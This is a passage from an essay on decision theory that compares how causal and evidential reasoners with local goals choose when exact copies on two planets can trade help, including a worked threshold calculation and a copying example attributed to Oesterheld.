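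Correlation would matter if the copies could help each other. Suppose, unrealistically, that a ship lands on each of two planets that have matched exactly until today. Each agent can unload its ship, which raises its own planet's chance of staying habitable by 5 percentage points, or send it to the other planet, where the equipment will add 8 points because the crew can assemble it properly on the way. On either theory, an agent that cares about the total would send the ship, since 8 is more than 5. Agents that have a here goal and reason causally each keep their ship, so each planet gains 5 points instead of the 8 it would have gained if both had sent theirs.

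An evidential reasoner with a here goal needs to know how likely the other agent is to make the same choice. If that probability is q, sending the ship brings this planet an expected 8q points and keeping it brings 5 + 8(1 − q). Sending is better if q is above 13/16, or about 81 per cent. If the agent's only estimate of q were the novelist's 2/3, it should keep the ship, for an expected 7.7 points rather than 5.3. Two exact copies that have matched up to the moment of choosing will probably agree far more often than that, so the agent should send the ship.

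A causal reasoner could also arrive at this exchange if the second planet did not exist yet. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a being who can copy people announces that it will copy you tonight and enter you and your copies in the donation game tomorrow. If you can bind yourself today to cooperate, you cause all the copies to cooperate, because they will inherit the commitment. An agent about to build a duplicate of Earth could likewise bind itself first. The copies in distant space did not come from the agent, so they cannot inherit its commitments.
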